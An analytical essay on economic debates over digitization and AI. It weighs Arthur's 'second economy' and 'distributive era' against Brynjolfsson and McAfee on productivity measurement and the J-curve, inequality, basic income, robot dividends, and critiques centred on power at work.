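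The argument is appealing partly because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of building blocks. Going from ten blocks to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190, and the number of combinations of two or more from 1,013 to over a million. Digital blocks also remain available no matter how many people use them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee conclude that growth isn't over but is "being held back by our inability to process all the new ideas fast enough".

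This concession matters more than Brynjolfsson and McAfee allow. Most combinations are worthless, and finding the good ones takes time and money. If the search is the bottleneck, a larger stock of building blocks doesn't guarantee faster growth. Gordon can also accept that new combinations exist. He only needs to show that recent ones raise output by less than electricity and running water did, and a photo app is weak evidence against that.

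Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, three economists who study how AI might help with this search, put Arthur on the same side as Brynjolfsson and McAfee and describe the pessimists' case as primarily empirical. Gordon's evidence is the growth of total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined. In the United States, it grew by 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by only 0.40 percent from 2004 to 2014, with a partial recovery during the computer boom in between. The building-block view explains how innovation can continue, but it doesn't predict a rate to check against these figures. Arthur (2025), in *Combinatorial Evolution*, extends the mechanism to chemistry, mathematics, language and parts of biology, and a theory that general can't settle how fast one country will grow in one decade.

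Arthur himself answered Gordon differently in 2017. He divided the history into three phases, placing the dot-com boom in the second, and held that a third had since begun. That leaves room for another productivity surge, but it doesn't indicate how large the surge would be either.

### What the size estimate measures

In 2011, Arthur estimated the size of the second economy using a growth rate of 2.4 percent a year. At that rate, an economy of 100 in 1995 reaches about 204 in 2025, and he counts the added 104 as the second economy. His own ranges for productivity growth and for the share due to digitization allow rates from about 1.6 to 3 percent a year, which would make the addition between about 61 and 143.

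Arthur applied the growth rate of an unusually good decade to three decades, and actual growth was slower. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew about 2.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2007, but only about 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. From 1995 to 2025 the average was roughly 2.1 percent, which takes 100 to about 187. Even if digitization had caused all of that growth, it would have added 87, not 104. With Arthur's lower share of 65 percent, it would have added about 50.

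Even with a better growth rate, a contribution to growth would not be a separate economy. If fertilizer doubles the yield of a wheat field, half the harvest depends on the fertilizer, but there is still one harvest, and all of it depends on the land. In the same way, most of the 187 in 2025 came from people, buildings and machines working with software, and nobody can separate the digital part and compare its size with the rest.

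The estimate also doesn't measure how much the economy depends on autonomous processes, which is what Arthur most wanted to show. That dependence can be much larger than the productivity gains from those processes. If every server stopped tomorrow, airlines and banks would stop too, and output would fall by far more than computers have added to it since 1995. Arthur's examples are about dependence, and he used productivity figures because they were available.

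### Free goods and an economy with no GDP

By 2017 Arthur no longer trusted those figures. GDP adds up goods and services at their prices. Email has almost no cost and usually no price, so when it replaces postage, measured output falls even if people send more messages. He grants that email may help other businesses and that former postal workers may find more productive jobs, but he still thinks free services bias GDP downward overall.

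Arthur then imagines an economy in which autonomous processes provide everything people need, from food to entertainment. Nobody works, earns wages or pays for anything. GDP would be zero, and he says productivity would be zero too, even though everyone's needs would be met. He calls the example imaginary but also says "it is what we are heading toward".

The example shows that GDP and well-being can diverge, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Autonomous farms and kitchens would still use energy, land and materials, and as long as somebody owns these and can charge for them, the economy has prices and a GDP. Falling prices alone don't produce Arthur's result, because statisticians correct for them. A cup of coffee sold at half the price still counts as one cup in inflation-adjusted GDP. Only goods that people stop paying for drop out. His claim about productivity is also slightly wrong.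 He defines productivity as GDP per worker, and with no GDP and no workers that is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee share the complaint about free goods but still treat productivity as the main test of progress, and they quote Paul Krugman's remark that in the long run it is "almost everything". Brynjolfsson has since tried to measure what GDP misses. In 2019, he, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers reported experiments in which Americans chose between keeping a digital service and giving it up for money. The median person wanted about $8,400 to go without email for a year, and about $17,500 to go without search engines. These sums can't simply be added to GDP, since people would demand even more to give up running water, which is also cheap. But they show that email, Arthur's example, brings large benefits, and that economists can still use measurement to study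 them.

Arthur's position has some support. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don’t*, reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks the AI transformation may barely show up in statistics. But if statistics miss the most important effects, productivity figures can't support or undermine Arthur's position. He would need other evidence, such as a measure of how much work runs without people, and he hasn't proposed one.

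### The productivity J-curve and the evidence to 2026

With Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, Brynjolfsson developed his argument about delayed gains into what they call the productivity J-curve. A general-purpose technology requires reorganization and training. Productivity statistics count the labor and money used for this work but largely leave out what it creates, which is mostly intangible.

Suppose a company's 100 workers make 100 units. The company moves ten of them to redesigning its processes, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the ten workers are building something valuable. When the redesign is complete, all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28 percent from its low point, but the real improvement on the original 100 is 15 percent. The statistics understate progress at first and overstate it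 later, and a graph of the error dips and then rises like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the intangible investments connected with computer hardware and software would have made US total factor productivity about 16 percent higher than the official level by the end of 2017.

The J-curve could explain why productivity growth slowed while digital technology advanced. It is also convenient for optimists, because during the dip in measured productivity, a technology that will eventually raise productivity looks the same as one that never will. Unlike Arthur's 2017 argument, though, it predicts that the gains will eventually appear in the official figures, so their absence after a long enough wait would count against it.

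Brynjolfsson thinks the rise has begun. In February 2026 he argued in the Financial Times that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and that companies were starting to benefit from their earlier investments in AI. But that growth only matches the average from 2000 to 2007, and productivity often jumps for a year for reasons unrelated to technology. The J-curve also implies that measured productivity growth would overstate the real gain during any such rise.

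Forecasts for the coming years differ widely. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Leam, 2026) describes three scenarios from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which GDP grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent a year. Leam objects that economic studies of AI rarely address what the higher productivity will be for, and that growth depends on technology meeting people's needs. At the highest rate, the economy would double in about five years, with unemployment at 12 percent. Arthur described such prosperity without enough jobs in 2011, but by 2017 he no longer expected it to show up in GDP, as it plainly would in this scenario.

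## Who gets a share of what is produced

Rapid growth would do little for the unemployed 12 percent in that scenario unless they had another source of income. Arthur came to see this as the economy's main problem. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also expected the gains to be unequal, but in their 2014 book they relied mostly on better skills and faster growth to spread them.

### From a worry to a thesis

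Arthur argued in 2017 that the economy produces enough for everyone, but that jobs, which have been the main way to get a share, are becoming scarcer. He concluded that access to what is produced now matters more than production.

Arthur raised the question of who shares in what is produced only near the end of his 2011 essay, which was mainly about the economic activity carried out by servers. He wrote that there might be "prosperity without full access for many". Farm workers had moved into factories and factory workers into services, and he feared that service workers would have no new sector to move into. He nevertheless called the problem "by no means insoluble", though he introduced every remedy with "perhaps". In his 2017 essay, he announced at the start a "distributive era", in which distribution matters more than production, and gave the subject nearly half the essay.

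In 2011 Arthur wrote that the West had distributed wealth through jobs for centuries. In 2017 he wrote that it had done so for "only 200 or 300 years", and that before then people had lived from farm labor, craft workshops, piecework or inheritance. He may have meant about the same length of time in both cases, but in the later account he presents jobs as one arrangement among several, which a society could replace.

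The claim that jobs are becoming scarcer is the weakest premise, because employment among Americans aged 25 to 54 has largely recovered since 2011.

Arthur's conclusion could hold even if jobs stay plentiful, because workers get a smaller share if pay falls behind output. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) considers mass unemployment unlikely but predicts slower wage growth and possibly falling real wages. Data centers employ very few people relative to the capital invested in them, and they draw investment away from housing and factories, which need many more workers. On this account, AI reduces the demand for labor even where it can't do the workers' tasks.

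### The Keynes point

Keynes predicted in a 1930 essay that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a hundred years later, and US output per person was already in that range by 2017. Such a rise requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. Keynes thought it might solve humanity's "economic problem" of producing enough. Arthur discussed the essay at the end of his 2011 article and was surprised by its accuracy. In 2017 he used the term "Keynes point" for the threshold at which the economy produces enough for everyone, and wrote that "we" had reached it.

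Keynes was less worried about distribution than about how people would use their leisure. He called technological unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected people to share the remaining work by working a 15-hour week. The idea that many people might lose access to plenty is mostly Arthur's addition.

Arthur supports his claim by dividing total US household income of $8.495 trillion among 116 million households. Each would get about $73,000, which he considers enough for a decent middle-class life. This is the average household income, and Arthur doesn't define the standard that makes it sufficient. His calculation also allots a single person the same amount as a family of five, and it covers only a rich country. World output in 2017 was about $11,000 per person, compared with about $60,000 in the United States.

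A larger problem is that Arthur takes the $8.495 trillion as given. If every household received $73,000 whatever its members did, working more would bring a household almost nothing, and some people would work less. If total income fell by a quarter, each share would be about $55,000. Arthur isn't proposing equal shares and uses the figure only to show that there is enough to go around, but it shows this only if people keep working. In 2011 he had written that the second economy would produce wealth "no matter what we do". That might be true of a fully autonomous economy, which would have no workers to discourage, but the American economy had about 150 million workers in 2017.

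Arthur's average is more useful for showing how unequal actual incomes are. According to a central banker's speech on the Bank for International Settlements website, the top fifth of US households earned 52 percent of all income in 2024 and the bottom fifth earned 3 percent. If those shares applied to Arthur's total, the top fifth would average about $190,000 per household and the bottom fifth about $11,000.

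### The distributive era

Arthur expects governments to increasingly judge policies by whether they give people access to goods, usually through jobs. Growth would then be desirable as long as it creates jobs, and he notes that supporters of fracking already defend it on these grounds.

Arthur has some sympathy for free markets but thinks they will be harder to defend. As he summarizes the theory, a free market in air travel wastes no resources if certain conditions hold. It also produces losers, such as small airlines and people in remote places, so everyone gains only if the winners compensate them. He writes that winners have rarely done so in the United States and Britain. Losers could once find other jobs, but he thinks that has become harder.

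Arthur adds that unregulated markets often become concentrated because companies that get ahead lock in their advantage. But earlier in the same essay, he says the advantages of being large or early are limited, since the components of external intelligence "tend to slide into the public domain". If they do, customers will get much of the benefit cheaply without government help. If a few companies keep control of them, those companies can charge for access, and the distribution problem gets worse.

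Arthur regards production as a problem for economics and engineering, and distribution as a political one. He therefore expects a long period of experiment, with populist parties promising better access to the economy. Eventually he foresees new parties offering a "Scandinavian solution", in which capitalists guide production and governments look after who gets what. He thinks Europe will find this easier than the United States. But Scandinavian countries fund generous benefits through high taxes and high employment. A country short of jobs would need another source of revenue.

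Arthur thinks people will mainly need access to physical goods and personal services, because virtual services cost almost nothing. Some people would earn that access through jobs that require empathy, such as kindergarten teaching and social work, with shorter weeks and shared positions. Others would be paid for activities that are now voluntary, such as mentoring young people. He also says a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, is almost certain.

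He doesn't suggest an amount or a way to pay for it. Giving $1,000 a month to each of about 250 million American adults would cost $3 trillion a year, more than a third of the household income in his calculation. Taxes could recover part of that from people who don't need it.

### Bounty, spread and three divides

Brynjolfsson and McAfee also think that digital technology makes society richer without making everyone richer. In slides published by the Finnish research institute ETLA, Brynjolfsson (2016) wrote that "there is no economic law that everyone, or even most people, will benefit". Arthur is mainly concerned with people who have no job, while Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe inequality between more and less skilled workers, between superstars and everyone else, and between capital and labor.

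A tax program that replaces a thousand tax preparers could widen the income gaps between more and less skilled workers, between top performers and everyone else, and between owners of capital and workers. The preparers lose income while programmers gain it. Since copying software costs almost nothing, nearly every customer can buy the best program, and the makers of a slightly worse one may earn very little. If the programmers who made the best program work for a salary, most of the profit goes to shareholders. Retraining the preparers as programmers would narrow the first gap, but it wouldn't make room for a second successful program or give the preparers a share of the profits.

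Generative AI may narrow the skills divide, at least among people who have jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent overall and by about 30 percent among less experienced and less skilled agents. Using it, agents with two months' experience matched those with six. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, also cites a randomized experiment in which AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers.

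Leigh nevertheless expects owners of capital to gain the most. He warns that a few companies with the leading models could become "toll roads across the economy", whereas Arthur expected external intelligence to be hard for anyone to own. Higher productivity helps novices only if someone hires them, and the payroll study found that firms were hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations.

Skilled workers may lose out too. The support assistant was trained on conversations that included the best agents' answers, and some call-center operators told Brynjolfsson that they no longer needed to hire as many of those agents. In the McKinsey interview *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, he calls this short-sighted and says companies should reward people for the future value of their knowledge. A company that needs new answers has good reason to do that, but it has less reason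 to pay for answers it has already recorded. AI could therefore make workers more equal partly by lowering the pay of the best ones.

### Education and wage support

In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee recommend better education, more infrastructure, more immigration and support for entrepreneurs, who would find new work for people whose jobs machines had taken. They also welcome new forms of organization such as TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, because they believe these companies raise the value of human labor. Spencer (2017) notes in *Work in and beyond the Second Machine Age* that they reject alternatives to capitalism and admit that their agenda is fairly modest.

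Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider a basic income but prefer a negative income tax because they value work itself. They argue that work gives people dignity, structure and a community as well as money.

A negative income tax pays people part of the difference between their earnings and a threshold. With a threshold of $40,000 and a rate of 50 percent, someone who earns nothing receives $20,000. Someone who earns $20,000 receives $10,000 and ends up with $30,000, so working still raises their income. A basic income of $20,000 with a 50 percent tax on the first $40,000 of earnings would leave both people with the same amounts. The incentive to work depends on how fast support shrinks as earnings rise, and it can shrink quickly or slowly under either program. The US earned income tax credit, which only people with earnings can claim, rewards work more directly.

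Perez, an economist who studies technological revolutions, considers Brynjolfsson and McAfee's tax proposals too limited. In *Second Machine Age of Fifth Technological Revolution?* (2018), she agrees with taxing superstars but asks whether the whole tax system needs a radical transformation.

### Ownership and bargaining power

In their 2015 essay on horses, Brynjolfsson and McAfee still recommended education and growth for the near future. They also suggested prizes and financial incentives for technology that supports human labor instead of replacing it. For a time when labor might lose much of its value, they looked to capital ownership. People can own capital, so they can share it to replace income lost to robots. But most people own little. The essay quotes the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more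 than 5 percent of its wealth.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee propose a "robot dividend" that would give people a share of the income machines generate. They suggest Alaska's Permanent Fund as a possible model. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays eligible residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. Alaskans approved the fund by two to one, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect voters elsewhere to protect themselves too, perhaps by restricting some technologies that destroy jobs. They add that people can revolt if governments ignore them.

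The Alaskan dividend shows that such a scheme can work politically, but its $1,884 payment is less than 3 percent of Arthur's $73,000. Alaska also had the advantage of already owning the oil rights that provided the revenue. A government that wanted to pay a robot dividend would first have to tax the owners of the machines or buy shares in them.

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, is more doubtful that workers could secure a share later. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Brynjolfsson argues that as machines imitate people more closely, they can replace them more easily, and workers lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. If machines instead augment people, by helping them do things they couldn't do before, workers remain necessary and can insist on a share of the value.

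This weakens the 2015 reassurance that people could protect themselves by voting or revolting after their labor had lost its value, because by then they might have too little power to win much. Brynjolfsson therefore wants to change the technology before that happens. He thinks technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate, partly because the United States taxes labor more heavily than capital.

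Brynjolfsson has kept to this position since. He and three other researchers organized a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed. In *We Must Act Now* (2026), the announcement by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which he directs, he calls for guiding AI "to complement humans rather than simply imitate them" so that it brings prosperity to the many. McAfee was not one of the organizers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘It’s not going away’* that the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects much smaller productivity gains from AI than Brynjolfsson does, shares his aim of complementing workers.

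The statement contains no policy prescriptions, according to Poets&Quants (2026), a news site about business schools. In his McKinsey interview that year, Brynjolfsson said he was optimistic about productivity but worried about inequality and the centralization of power. He mentioned public investment in education, support for training, and the use of AI as a teacher as remedies, which address skills much more directly than the centralization of power.

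How well a policy would work depends on which divide widens. Training might help displaced workers, but it would do little if most of the gains went to capital regardless of people's skills. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, analyze scenarios that combine faster growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a higher share of income for capital. Given the uncertainty, they see particular value in policies that work across several scenarios.

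### Power at work

Spencer, an economist at the University of Leeds, argues that Brynjolfsson and McAfee treat technology as neutral and consider power only when they discuss how the gains are divided. He thinks the problem starts earlier, because employers already have more power than workers and use it to decide which technologies to develop and how to use them.

Spencer's examples concern people who have jobs. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee endorse, lets companies pay people for small data-processing tasks. Spencer cites research by Birgitta Bergvall-Kåreborn and Debra Howcroft, who found that these workers did repetitive tasks for well below the minimum wage and without social protection. Amazon also used digital devices to monitor its warehouse workers, and other employers used scheduling software to cut idle time from the working day. Technology could therefore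 produce "more and worse jobs" instead of mass unemployment.

Spencer objects that Brynjolfsson and McAfee advise workers to get an education and not to organize. He adds that McAfee defended the free market in 2015 and opposed more regulation of business by the state and trade unions. Spencer also rejects their view that paid work is the main route to a healthy society, and would rather minimize such work.

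Spencer bases his explanation on Marx's theory that profit comes from work employers don't pay for, which most economists reject. But his examples don't depend on that theory. Under almost any theory of profit, an employer can use software to make people work harder, and a larger supply of skilled workers won't prevent that. Brynjolfsson's The Turing Trap answers part of the criticism by treating the direction of technology as a choice, but it doesn't address jobs in which technology keeps workers necessary and makes their work worse.

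Spencer proposes stronger legal protection for gig workers and, eventually, firms owned by their workers. Worker ownership would help in a warehouse with thousands of employees, but much less in a data center, where a few employees would share all the profits. A public fund like Alaska's would spread those profits more widely.

Arthur avoids some of this criticism. He says outright that distribution is political, expects less paid work, and asks how people will find meaning without it. But he treats production as a matter for engineers and economists, and so makes the same separation that Spencer objects to. He describes jobs as disappearing into the second economy, although companies decide which tasks to automate and what to do with the savings. He also says little about monitored warehouse workers, because their jobs still give them access to what is produced.

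Arthur takes comfort from nineteenth-century Britain, where industrial production grew enormously while children worked 12-hour shifts and families crowded into tenements. Conditions improved over 30 to 50 years, or arguably a century or more. He credits the improvement to social reformers, doctors, nurses, lawyers, suffragists and indignant politicians, but doesn't mention the trade unions that campaigned for shorter hours and better pay.
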